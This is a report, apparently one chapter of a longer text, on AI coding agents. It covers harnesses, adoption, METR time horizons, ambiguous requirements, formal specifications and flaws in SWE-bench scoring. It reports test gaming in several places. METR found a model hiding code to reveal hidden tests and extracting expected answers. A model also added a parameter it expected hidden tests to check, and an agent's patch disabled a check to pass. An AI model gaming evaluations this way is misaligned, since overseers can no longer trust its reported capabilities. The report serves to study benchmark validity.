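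A harness can also make an agent more consistent without raising its best results much. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) ran three models in three harness settings on long AI research tasks. Changing the harness shifted each model's best score out of three attempts by at most 0.035, but shifted the average of the three attempts by up to 0.055 for Kimi K2.7 Code. The models ranked in the same order in all three settings.

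For models in well-made harnesses, the choice of harness seems to affect the pass rate less than the most quoted pairs of scores suggest. It can affect cost much more than pass rate. In Liu and Han's runs, the cost difference between harnesses ranged from under 10% to a factor of three or four, depending on the model.

A better model can greatly improve an agent even when the user keeps the same harness. In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, the developer Willison (2026) recalls that after Claude Code was introduced in February 2025, he had to correct it too often to use it every day. With Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, the result was usually right the first time. This is one programmer's impression, and Anthropic may have improved the harness in the meantime, but he noticed a similar change in OpenAI's Codex agent when new models came out the same month.

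### Interactive and autonomous agents

Interactive agents such as Claude Code or a locally run Codex work on the developer's own copy of the repository, while autonomous ones such as GitHub's Copilot coding agent or a remotely run Codex work on a copy elsewhere. Both use the same loop and differ mainly in when a person can intervene.

In the export example, a developer watching an interactive agent would see the plan before the agent wrote any code. If she wanted the separator in the program's settings menu instead of a typed option, she could correct the plan in one sentence. An autonomous agent that misread the request would build, test and document the wrong feature, and she would find out only during review. But she wouldn't have to watch it, and she could assign several issues at once. Autonomous agents therefore suit requests that are easy to state completely and easy to check afterwards.

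A remote agent needs a copy of the project in which the tests run, with the right libraries and any database the program uses. Without these, tests fail for reasons unrelated to the change, and the error messages mislead the model. An agent on the developer's own computer usually has everything installed already, but its commands run on a machine that may also hold her passwords and private files.

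Product names don't reliably show which kind of tool someone is using. "Copilot" can mean autocomplete, a chat window or an autonomous agent, so surveys that record only whether developers use Copilot group together very different ways of working.

### How widely developers use these tools

In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) measured AI use by examining code rather than relying on self-reports, as surveys do. They trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python functions and applied it to the 31 million functions in 80 million GitHub commits made by 200,000 developers from 2019 through 2024.

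Training the classifier required examples known to be written by humans or by AI. Most of the human examples dated from 2018, before capable code models existed. For the AI examples, one language model described each human function in English, and a second model wrote a new function from the description. Both functions in a pair did the same job, so the classifier had to learn differences in style rather than subject. Given one function of each kind from outside the training data, it rated the AI-written one as more likely to be AI-written about 96% of the time.

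By December 2024, AI was writing an estimated 30.1% of the Python functions contributed by developers in the United States. The share was about 24% in Germany, 23% in France, 22% in India, 15% in Russia and 12% in China. American use jumped after the releases of Copilot, ChatGPT and GPT-4. New GitHub users used AI for 41% of their code, and the most experienced users for 28%. Men and women used it about equally.

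The estimate covers only Python in public GitHub projects, and the figure for China may be misleading because many programmers there use Gitee instead. The classifier also labels every function as either human-written or AI-written, although a developer may have typed half of it and accepted the rest from autocomplete. Still, the American figure is close to those Microsoft and Google had given for their own code. GitHub's claim that Copilot wrote 40% of the code in languages such as Python, which thakkarparth007 mentions, is higher, presumably because it covered only people who used Copilot.

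These data end two months before Claude Code appeared, so they describe the period of autocomplete and chat. If agents became reliable enough for daily work in late 2025, as Willison found, the 30% is probably well below the share in 2026. Agents also make such shares harder to interpret. A developer who commits 400 lines from an agent and 10 lines of her own in a separate commit has used AI for 98% of the lines but only half of the commits.

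### How long a task an agent can complete

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, rates agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured as the time a human expert needs. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. When an agent succeeds at a task, the expert time is usually several times longer than the time the agent took.

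GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, the task length at which it had an even chance of success overall. Its success rate varied widely between individual tasks of similar length. Among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

By mid-2026 METR could no longer give a firm number for a leading model. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than with any public model it had run in the same harness. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the results under three scoring rules:

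| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | About 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | About 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

METR considers none of the three values a robust measurement. Even the lowest is about five times GPT-5's time horizon, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. The two higher values are also far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or longer, and METR calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still described the capabilities of new models as increasingly hard to measure.

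A horizon of 11 hours also doesn't mean an agent can replace 11 hours of a developer's ordinary work. METR's human experts were new to each project, so their times resemble those of a new employee or a freelancer, and someone who knew the code would often be faster. The tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and a computer can grade the results. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

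## What a description leaves unsaid

METR's tasks clearly specify what a finished solution must do, but a request at work may be a single sentence. Such a request can be ambiguous, with several reasonable readings, or incomplete, omitting some of the cases the program will have to handle. It can also rely on unstated conventions, which the requester left out because any colleague would know them.

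### One request, several refund functions

Suppose a developer at an online shop types, "Write a function that refunds a returned item." A customer has bought three items for €40, €25 and €15, with a coupon that takes €10 off any order of €70 or more. She paid €70 instead of €80, and now she returns the €15 item. The request allows at least three functions:

```
# Give back the listed price
def refund_listed(order, item):
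    return item.price

# Give back this item's share of what the customer paid
def refund_share(order, item):
    return item.price * order.paid / order.total

# Charge the customer as if she had never bought the item
def refund_rebilled(order, item):
    return order.paid - after_coupon(order.total - item.price)
```

`refund_listed` returns €15 and `refund_share` returns €13.125. `refund_rebilled` returns only €5, because the remaining €65 of goods no longer qualifies for the coupon. A shop could reasonably want any of these. Without a coupon, all three functions return the same amount, so they would all pass a unit test based on an ordinary order. The word "refunds" is also ambiguous, since it could mean calculating the amount or sending the money.

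The request also doesn't cover a customer who returns the same item twice, returns an item after a year, or paid partly with a gift card. All three functions would refund the same item a second time.

A description may not mention the conventions programmers follow for money and payments. They avoid ordinary floating-point numbers for money because these can't store most decimal fractions exactly. In Python, 0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004. The program also has to round amounts such as €13.125. Python's `round` gives 13.12 because it rounds a tie to the even digit, while a shop that rounds halves up would pay €13.13. Software often resends a request when a connection fails, so a function that sends money should be idempotent, meaning that a repeated request has no further effect. Maintainers also judge changes by conventions specific to their project, such as which existing function sends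 payments.

Only the shop can decide what happens to the coupon. But the rule against using floating-point numbers for money applies to every task of this sort, so a team can write it down once.

### Requirements that the model has read but doesn't meet

A model can write a wrong program even when the description is complete. In 2021, OpenAI tested Codex on long but complete docstrings, built by chaining together operations from a set of 13 simple ones on text, such as converting it to lowercase or removing every third character. Each added operation cut the pass rate by a factor of roughly two to three, whereas a programmer who can chain two of these operations can usually chain ten.

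Codex also failed to apply each operation to the right variables. One docstring described a function that adds 3 to y, subtracts 4 from both x and w, and returns the product of the four numbers x, y, z and w. The function Codex wrote changed y and x but not w, and returned z times w. For x = 5, y = 1, z = 2 and w = 6, it returns 12 instead of 16.

DeepMind's 2022 experiments with AlphaCode came closer to separating the effects of missing information from those of difficult wording. AlphaCode solved problems much more often when researchers simplified the problem statements. Swapping words for synonyms made little difference, but AlphaCode solved far fewer problems when researchers removed details that the solutions depended on.

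Both results are now out of date. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models on 1,006 contest problems whose descriptions had a median length of 206 words. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 97.5% of them with one program per problem. The problems are public, so seeing them in training may have helped, but long descriptions are no longer the obstacle they were for Codex.

Agents may not follow all of a project's conventions for how it is built, even when every convention is written down. *Constraint Decay*, a study by Dente, Satriani and Papotti cited in Dhuri's *Specification Before Generation* (2026), found that agents building the server side of an application complied less well as requirements accumulated about its architecture, its database and the library connecting the application to the database.

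### The language of the request

The program a developer gets can depend on whether she describes the task in English, Hindi or Chinese. In *Large Language Models for Code Generation from Multilingual Prompts*, Afrin, Midolo and colleagues (2026) translated 230 Python and 230 Java tasks from open-source projects from English into four other languages. Native speakers corrected every translation. Three models then attempted each task ten times in each of the five languages, producing 69,000 programs.

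English prompts did not always give the highest pass rate. In Python, all three models did better with Chinese prompts than with English ones, and GPT-4o mini's pass rate rose from 23% to 30%. In Java, Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 37% of the time with English prompts and 18% with Hindi prompts. The advantage of Chinese did not hold on a second benchmark, in which models wrote whole Python classes, so it was probably not a general property of the models.

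Putting the same request in two languages can expose a gap in it. In one example, a model wrote two programs to check a folder's contents, one from an English prompt and one from a Chinese prompt. The English prompt produced a program that checked that the required files and subfolders were present. The program from the Chinese prompt ignored the subfolders but checked that one of the files contained valid data with the right fields. Afrin and colleagues regard both as legitimate ways to do the task.

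The low pass rates probably have more to do with missing context than with language. The models saw only each function's signature and docstring, although the functions came from real projects and often depended on code in other files.

*A Study on the Impact of Natural Language Differences in Prompts* (Tokumasu, Kondo and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts in English, Japanese and Chinese on problems from two contest sites, AtCoder and LeetCode, and on BigCodeBench, a set of more practical tasks. For commercial models, the typical gap between the best and worst language was 2.7 percentage points on AtCoder, 11.5 on BigCodeBench and 15.6 on LeetCode. Models tended to do best in the languages each site uses for its problems. LeetCode offers English and Chinese, so the researchers had to translate its problems into Japanese.

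That pattern makes the gaps hard to interpret. A model's training data may have included the published wording but can't have included a new translation, so part of the gap may reflect familiarity with the problem rather than skill in the language. The LeetCode samples were also small. There were only 16 easy problems, so a gap of 18.7 points is a difference of three problems.

Translating the request first does not reliably help. When Tokumasu and colleagues used software to translate AtCoder problems into English, the open models typically gained 3.2 points and the commercial ones lost 5.3. Most models in both studies date from 2024 or early 2025, and it is unclear how much of the effect remains in the leading models of late 2026.

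### Asking the user

The obvious response to an ambiguous request is to ask a question. For the refund function, an agent could ask the developer whether a return should cancel the coupon. She could answer more easily if the agent showed her the three amounts, €15, €13.13 and €5, because she could recognise the shop's policy without reading any code.

Answering questions takes up time that the tool is supposed to save. Three readings of the amount, two meanings of "refunds" and two ways to treat a second return make twelve possible programs. Three questions would identify the right one, but a developer who had to answer that many about every small function would soon go back to writing the code herself. A question is worth asking if the answer changes what the program does in cases that will occur and the agent can't find it in the project.

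An agent could find such questions by writing several programs, running them on the same inputs and looking for disagreements, much as AlphaCode did to form its clusters. If one program returns €15 and another €5, the agent can ask which is right. This method misses any assumption that all the programs share. If all twenty programs return the listed price, the agent has no sign that the shop might want something else.

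The user must also be available and know the answer. An autonomous agent that stops to ask may wait until the next morning for a reply, and a developer may have to ask whoever sets the refund policy. A beginner who has never heard of idempotency can't say whether she needs it. Still, the option to stop can matter a lot. In the ImpossibleBench experiments on tests that contradicted the description, GPT-5 passed far fewer of those tests once it could hand the task back to a human.

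### Writing the rules down first

Conventions are the easiest gap to fill in advance, and Dhuri measured the effect of doing so. He wrote a 267-word text of conventions for financial and healthcare software. Among other things, it requires exact decimal arithmetic or whole cents for money, rounding only at the final step, with halves rounded up, a time zone on every timestamp, and a check for repeated requests. He registered his hypotheses and method of analysis before running the experiment.

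Five models from five companies wrote Python code for 50 tasks, once from the task alone and once with the text in front of it. Dhuri kept the first answer that wasn't empty each time. Of the 500 he kept, 16 turned out to be cut off partway, but leaving out the affected tasks did not change the conclusion for any model. The tasks themselves did not state the rules, and the one that asked for a refund calculation never mentioned decimal arithmetic. Nine small programs then checked the answers for particular faults. These are the totals for all five models:

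| Subject | Tasks | Faults from the task alone | Faults with the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 12 | 66 | 8 |
| Repeated requests | 12 | 32 | 2 |
| Dates and times | 12 | 31 | 5 |
| Login and access | 14 | 19 | 8 |
| All | 50 | 148 | 23 |

Every model improved, and those that made the most faults without the rules improved the most. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 44 faults to 9, and GPT-5.6 Sol from 12 to 4. The wording of two date tasks already drew attention to time zones, and no model made a fault on either, with or without the rules. This is consistent with the idea that the models could already handle time zones and needed only a reminder, although two tasks are weak evidence.

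Dhuri worked alone, wrote the rules, the tasks and the checking programs, and has written a book promoting the method. The checks also look for exactly what the rules forbid. But Bandit, a security scanner developed independently of the rules, found 53 problems of at least medium severity in code written without the rules and 11 in code written with them, so the improvement is unlikely to be an artefact of the checks.

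The rules themselves may not have caused all of the improvement. Dhuri didn't try an equally long neutral text or an instruction to reason before coding, and he cites a study by Garg in which reasoning first, with no specification, reproduced much of the gain on easy tasks. He also didn't test whether the programs did what they were supposed to do, so a function with correct decimal arithmetic could still return the wrong refund.

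Many teams keep instruction files for their agents, but researchers at ETH Zurich found that these files brought no general improvement and raised costs by more than 20%. Dhuri suggests this is because most such files describe how a team works, whereas his text states what must be true of the result. This is plausible, but he has not yet tested it by giving an agent his rules in an instruction file.

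For the refund function, the rules would settle the arithmetic and the repeated requests, but not what happens to the coupon. Dhuri's text includes an instruction to read unclear requirements in the strictest way, but that could mean refunding €5, to protect the shop, or €15, to protect the customer.

### Looking for misreadings in what programs do

A model can also try to resolve an ambiguity by examining how its own programs behave. *BeSpec* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system and illustrates it with a contest problem about a list of numbers. A player may erase the number at position i if it is not divisible by i + 1, and the program must decide whether she can erase the whole list. The problem statement doesn't specify whether the remaining numbers move up after each erasure.

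For the list 1, 3, the answer depends on whether the 3 moves up after the 1 is erased. The player can erase the 1 because 2 does not divide it. If the 3 then moves up to position 1, she can erase it too, and the answer is yes. If it stays at position 2, she can't erase it because 3 divides 3, and the answer is no.

BeSpec first has a model rewrite the problem as a numbered list of requirements. The model then uses the list to predict properties that any correct program should have, in a form a computer can check. It also writes up to 20 candidate programs and a set of inputs. Software runs the programs on these inputs and compares the results with the predictions. A mismatch may mean that the prediction is wrong, that a program has a bug, or that a requirement is unclear. To decide whether the problem requires the predicted property, the system checks the published examples, then checks whether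 the programs that pass them agree, and finally asks a model that sees only the original statement. If an unclear requirement caused the mismatch, the model rewrites that requirement and generates new programs.

Unlike an ordinary test, a property can be checked without knowing the right output. For the shop, one property is that a customer who returns everything should get back exactly what she paid. `refund_listed` fails this check because it refunds €80 for an order that cost €70. Even `refund_share` is off by a cent if it rounds halves up, because the three refunds of €35.00, €21.88 and €13.13 add up to €70.01. The request therefore needs a rule for leftover cents, which the developer might never have thought of.

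Xu and colleagues compared BeSpec with nine other methods on contest-style problems. With GPT-5 mini, BeSpec solved an average of 70.6% over six sets of tests, against 64.6% for the best of the other methods and 50.7% for a single direct answer. With a smaller Qwen coding model, the figures were 44.0%, 35.6% and 19.2%. Some of the gain must come from having 20 programs to choose from, but not all of it, because SpecFix, an earlier method that also used 20, solved only 61.8% with GPT-5 mini. With that model, BeSpec used about 105,000 tokens per problem, 30 times as many as a direct answer.

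A model judge attributed only 37 of the 1,063 remaining failures to a faulty specification. Most of the others were wrong algorithms, crashes or programs that ran too slowly. The judge agreed with a human on 80% of a sample, so the exact number is uncertain, but misreading was evidently not the main remaining difficulty.

This result may not carry over to everyday requests. A contest problem has one intended reading, which can usually be recovered by studying the statement and examples carefully. But if a request doesn't mention coupons, studying it won't reveal the shop's coupon policy. BeSpec never asks the user, so it would settle on some reading anyway.

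### Whether a formal specification solves the problem

A formal specification has a single precise meaning, so it might seem to remove the difficulty altogether. VeriContest allows a direct test. Xie and colleagues paired each of their 1,006 problems with a formal specification for Verus, a tool that checks programs in the language Rust. Each specification states what the input must satisfy and how the output must relate to it. The models wrote Rust programs from the ordinary description, from the formal specification, or from both. These are the percentages that passed all the tests for six of the ten models:

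| Model | Description | Formal specification | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.5 | 77.4 | 84.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.4 | 77.2 | 80.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.6 | 89.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 92.1 | 66.8 | 73.1 |
| Qwen 3.6 (27B) | 82.5 | 43.9 | 51.6 |

All ten models did worse when given the formal specification along with the description, even though the specification only added information. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 95.43% to 80.62%.

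Xie and colleagues suggest that the models have trained on many problems in ordinary language with solutions, but on few formal specifications with matching code. The models' errors support this explanation. They often copied number types that exist only in Verus specifications into executable code, which then failed to compile. They also translated logical statements into code too literally. For example, a model may turn a condition that holds "for all" positions in a list into a loop over every position, which can be correct but too slow. Opus's programs exceeded the time limit on 42 problems.

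Unfamiliar notation doesn't explain all of the failures, though. About 65% of Opus's failures with both inputs were wrong answers or timeouts, not syntax errors. Even if every program with a syntax error had otherwise been correct, fixing those errors would have brought Opus to only about 87%.

The comparison also has limits that favour the plain description. The problems are public, so a familiar statement may lead a model to reproduce a known solution. Xie and colleagues found little overlap between their reference solutions and a large collection of public Rust code, but the models may still have memorised the same algorithms in Python or C++. Each model also had only one attempt and couldn't compile its program. A coding agent would see the compiler error about the wrong number type and probably fix it within a step or two.

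More importantly, contest descriptions are already nearly complete, so the formal version added little. A precise rule for the refund amount would add a great deal to the shop's one-line request. VeriContest therefore shows that these models handled formal specifications clumsily, but not that precision is useless when the description is vague.

Someone still has to write the specification, and when models wrote it from the description, GPT-5.5 got 57% right and Opus 27%. Proving that the program meets the specification was harder. Given a correct program and specification, GPT-5.5 succeeded on its first attempt in 14% of cases. On a smaller set of problems, it reached 48.5% after ten rounds of corrections based on Verus's error messages, so proofs may be a much smaller obstacle for agents that can run the checker.

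A proof that a program meets its specification is only as useful as the specification. In one case, Opus had to write a program to find the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list. The program was correct, and Opus proved that it met the specification. But the specification, which Opus had also written, required only that the result contain two numbers, so a program that always returned 0 and 0 would also have met it.

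Experts make such mistakes as well. Xie and colleagues corrected 132 of the benchmark's specifications, or 13%, while checking them. In one problem, the program must find a way to use up given numbers of tomato and cheese slices. The original specification allowed the program to return a solution only if one existed, but didn't require it to return one, so a program could return an empty answer every time. The correction changed "if" to "if and only if".

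*Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar danger in TLA+, a formal language that Amazon and Microsoft have used to verify large distributed systems. A specification can be well formed but leave out a fairness rule, which requires that certain steps eventually happen. For example, a payment system that never refunds anything satisfies the condition that it must never refund an item twice.

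Even a specification without such gaps can express the wrong policy. The shop could require every refund to equal the item's share of what the customer paid, rounded to the nearest cent, and a computer could prove that `refund_share` complies. But if the shop had intended returns to cancel the coupon, the function would still pay this customer €8.13 too much.

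## What a passing score on a repository benchmark shows

If the refund request were a benchmark task, its hidden tests would accept only one of the three amounts, and an agent that chose another reasonable reading would fail. The best-known coding-agent benchmarks use tasks from real software projects, where developers made many such decisions and wrote tests that depend on them. A score therefore depends on the tests and the task wording as well as the model.

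### How SWE-bench turns a resolved issue into a task

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from about 90,000 pull requests to 12 popular Python projects. They kept merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. For each one, they restored the repository to its state before the change and ran the new tests, first without the developer's fix and then with it. They dropped pull requests for which no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

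The model gets the text of the issue and the old repository, and has to produce a patch, a file listing the lines to add and remove. Grading software applies the patch and runs two sets of hidden tests. The fail-to-pass tests, F, failed on the old code and passed once the developer's fix was in place. The pass-to-pass tests, P, passed both before and after the fix, so they show whether a patch has broken something else. A patch y resolves the issue only if it passes every test in both sets:

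$$\text{resolved}(y) = \prod_{t \in F \cup P} \text{pass}(t, y)$$

Here pass(t, y) is 1 if test t passes with the patch applied and 0 if it fails.

For example, an issue might be titled "Exporting a filtered table drops the last row." The developer's pull request might add a test that filters a table down to three rows and checks that the exported file has three rows. That test belongs to F. An older test that exports an unfiltered table belongs to P. An agent that made every export write one extra row could pass the first test but would fail the second.

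On average, the issue is 195 words long and the repository has about 3,000 files. The gold patch, the developer's own fix, changes about 33 lines. The best model of 2023, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. A search program picked files that shared words with the issue, and the model wrote its patch in one go rather than working as an agent. The search had room for 27,000 tokens of code but missed every relevant file in almost half the tasks. Even when Jimenez and colleagues supplied the right files, Claude 2 resolved only 4.8%.

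### How OpenAI chose the 500 Verified tasks

Flaws in the benchmark caused some of those failures. In one task, a user reported that the machine-learning library scikit-learn ignored a setting called `copy`. The report did not ask for a warning, but the hidden test required one with the exact wording the developers had settled on while discussing the pull request.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an attempt to remove such tasks. OpenAI had 93 Python developers review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks, with three developers assigned to each. They scored each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the issue was, and again on whether the fail-to-pass tests would reject valid solutions. A 2 or 3 on either scale from any one developer was enough to remove the task. The reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests, and OpenAI discarded 68.3%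 in total. From the remaining 540 or so, it kept as many of the longest tasks as possible and chose the rest at random to make a set of 500.

GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on Verified. Verified has a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if some of the discarded tasks were impossible.

Most of the remaining tasks are small. The reviewers estimated that 196 of the 500 would take a developer less than 15 minutes, and that only 45 would take more than an hour. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) reports that 161 of them need a change of only one or two lines.

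### When a score is valid

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) defines a task as valid if its tests accept every solution that meets the description and reject all others. Tests that reject correct patches make the score too low, and tests that accept wrong or incomplete patches make it too high.

Even on a task that meets this definition, a model that has memorized the developer's fix can pass with a correct patch without having found the bug or worked out the repair. A score therefore measures skill only if each failure is due to a fault of the model and each pass comes from a complete solution that the model worked out itself.

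### Tests that reject correct fixes

By early 2026, progress on Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks, and published its findings on 23 February in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

The audit covered 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported. The reviewers found that 82 of the tasks (59.4%) had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible for any programmer to solve. In 49 of these, the tests enforced implementation details that the description left open. In another 26, the tests checked for functions that the description didn't mention. The other seven had miscellaneous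 problems.

The task pylint-4551 shows how a name can decide the outcome. Pylint is a tool for checking Python code, and it includes a program that draws diagrams of a project's classes. A user complained that the diagrams ignored type hints, the notes that programmers add to say what kind of value a variable holds, and asked to see `a : String` in the output. The developer who fixed this wrote a helper function and called it `get_annotation`. The hidden tests begin by importing that function:

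```
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

The name `get_annotation` does not appear in the issue. An agent could draw exactly the diagram the user wanted with a helper called `read_type_hint`, or with no helper, and the test file would still stop at this line with an import error, before running any of the tests below it.

In sympy-18199, the tests cover more than the task description. SymPy is a mathematics library, and its function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` looks for numbers x such that $x^n$ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. The description contains one issue, which reports that the function misses the answer 0 when a is a multiple of p. With a = 289, n = 5 and p = 17, for instance, 0 is a solution because 289 is 17 × 17 and leaves no remainder. But the developer's pull request resolved this issue and two others, and its notes also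 mention new support for values of p that aren't prime. The tests cover all three issues, and OpenAI found that models often made the described repair correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model had trouble with. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the full 500, so a model that solved every other task and none of these would score 83.6%, not far above the best score at the time. The 16.4% is already more than the 5–10% error rate that the research institute Epoch AI had estimated, according to its page *SWE-bench Verified*. OpenAI did not audit the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably, and tests that are too easy to pass would most likely be among those.

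### Tests that accept wrong fixes

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, looked for the opposite error, in which a wrong patch passes. They studied patches that three agents of the time had written and that had passed on SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so it can miss a bug that another test file would have caught. When they ran all the developers' tests, 7.8% of the passing patches failed.

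They then had a language model write tests on which the agent's patch and the gold patch behaved differently. These tests revealed a difference for 29.6% of the passing patches. A difference isn't necessarily an error, since an issue may leave the behaviour open, so the researchers examined 77 of these patches by hand and judged 28.6% of them certainly wrong. From both checks, they estimate that about 11% of passing patches were wrong and that the agents' scores were about 6 points too high.

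One of these patches also concerned SymPy. The library rejects points with imaginary coordinates, but in a mode that postpones calculation it also rejected ordinary points such as (1, 2). The gold patch corrects the check, while the agent's patch turns it off in that mode. With the agent's patch, the library accepts (1, 2) but also accepts points with imaginary coordinates, which no test in the benchmark covers.

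Task descriptions occasionally contain the solution. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) reports Verified tasks in which the issue spells out the gold patch and names the files to change. Passing one of these tasks shows that the model can apply a change it was given.

### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's problems or solutions in a model's training data. SWE-bench is especially exposed to it because its issues, fixes and tests were public on GitHub before it became a benchmark.

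OpenAI first noticed signs of contamination in GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a new parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1, and it added the parameter because it expected hidden tests to check the new behaviour. It may have learned this from Django's release notes, as a human expert could have, rather than from the benchmark, but in either case it passed because it knew what the developers had done next.

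In a broader check, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every Verified task. GPT-5 had each task's description, gold patch and tests, and up to 15 turns to try different ways of getting a model to reproduce what it had memorized. A judge model rated how much new, task-specific detail each answer contained.

All three models reproduced parts of some solutions or descriptions. Given a fragment of an issue about a missing username, GPT-5.2 wrote the exact line that the developers had added. That line also tests for a missing password, which the fragment had not mentioned. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted verbatim a two-line comment from the changed code. Gemini 3 Flash recited details of the issue and the fix when given only a task's ID.

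Because GPT-5 had the answers, it could have revealed some of them. A second judge model checked the strongest cases for such leaks, and OpenAI's staff reviewed the published examples. But OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks each model had memorized, so the probe shows that contamination exists but not how much it raises scores.

### How much familiarity raises scores

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave models only the issue text and the project's name and asked which file contained the bug. The best accuracy was 76% on Verified, against 53% on issues from other popular projects. Knowing a project's layout would help with this even if a model had never seen the issue, so the gap reflects familiarity with the projects as well as with the issues themselves.

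Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, ran a more direct experiment by disguising the repositories. They reworded the issues, renamed files and functions consistently, reordered definitions and rewrote some of the code near the bug without changing what it does. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, could become `LedgerSuite`. The bug and the tests stayed the same. These are the percentages of tasks the models solved:

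| Model | Tasks | Original | Disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Verified | 44.6 | 36.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Verified | 46.8 | 35.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Verified | 72.8 | 66.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 300 from Verified | 56.7 | 42.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 110 newer tasks | 17.3 | 17.3 |

Renaming caused most of the decline in performance, while rewording the issue had almost no effect. The models also needed more steps, mostly to navigate the repository. In one Django task, an agent produced the same patch in both versions, but it took 37 actions in the familiar repository and 217 in the disguised one.

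Part of the drop may have nothing to do with memory, because the name `QuerySet` makes it clear to any reader that the code deals with sets of queries, whereas `LedgerSuite` is misleading. The last row of the table is meant to rule this out, since those tasks are newer than the model and disguising them did not lower the score. However, 17.3% of 110 tasks is only 19 solved tasks, and a loss in proportion to the one on Verified would have been four or five tasks, which chance could hide. The experiment therefore makes it likely, though not certain, that familiarity adds several points to the Verified scores of models of this kind.

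A developer who works on Django benefits from a model's familiarity with Django, but a company with private code can't expect the same help.

Errors in different directions can also cancel. Suppose a model can resolve 70 of 100 issues. Overly strict tests reject 10 of its correct patches, weak tests accept 4 of its wrong ones, and the model passes 5 more because their fixes were in its training data. It scores 69, which looks accurate. An equally capable model trained without those fixes would score 64, and a buyer comparing the two would wrongly conclude that the first is better.

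### Dated problems and private tasks

One remedy is to score a model only on problems published after its training data ended. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) did this with dated problems from three programming contest sites. If the developer hadn't disclosed when the training data ended, it used the model's release date instead.

The dates also made contamination visible. A DeepSeek model did much worse on LeetCode problems released after August 2023, and GPT-4o's results dropped for problems from November 2023 onwards, when its training data ended. If the problems had just become harder, both models' results should have dropped at the same time.

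Dated problems have to be replaced over time, because newer models may have trained on them. A fair comparison of two models can use only problems newer than both models' training data, and there may be few of these. LiveCodeBench had 511 problems in May 2024, but only 349 were from September 2023 or later. Projects such as SWE-rebench, the source of the 110 newer tasks in the experiment above, collect fresh GitHub issues in the same way. With so few tasks, luck affects a score more than it does on Verified's 500. Fresh issues also come with the same sort of tests as old ones, so using them doesn't make the grading fairer.

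The other remedy is to keep the tasks out of training data. Deng and colleagues tried two ways to do this in SWE-Bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI published in September 2025. Its 731 public tasks come from projects under copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code on the same terms. They hoped AI companies would avoid training on such code for legal reasons. Another 276 tasks come from private code that Scale AI bought from startups, and 858 more remain unpublished so that researchers can later test whether models have been tuned to the public set.

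GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the public tasks and 15.7% of those from startups. Deng and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of commercial code. Contamination could also contribute, but the two sets of tasks differ in too many ways to tell.

Outsiders can't check private tasks for mistakes, so they have to trust the owner. The tasks also don't stay completely private, since anyone who tests a model over the internet sends them to the company that runs the model.

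### SWE-Bench Pro and OpenAI's second audit

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended Pro's public set instead. Pro's tasks are bigger, with gold patches that average 107 lines across four files. Each issue also comes with a list of requirements and, where necessary, the names of functions that the tests call. These additions are meant to prevent failures like the one in pylint-4551. OpenAI tested Pro for contamination and found a few cases, but no model could reproduce a complete gold patch verbatim.

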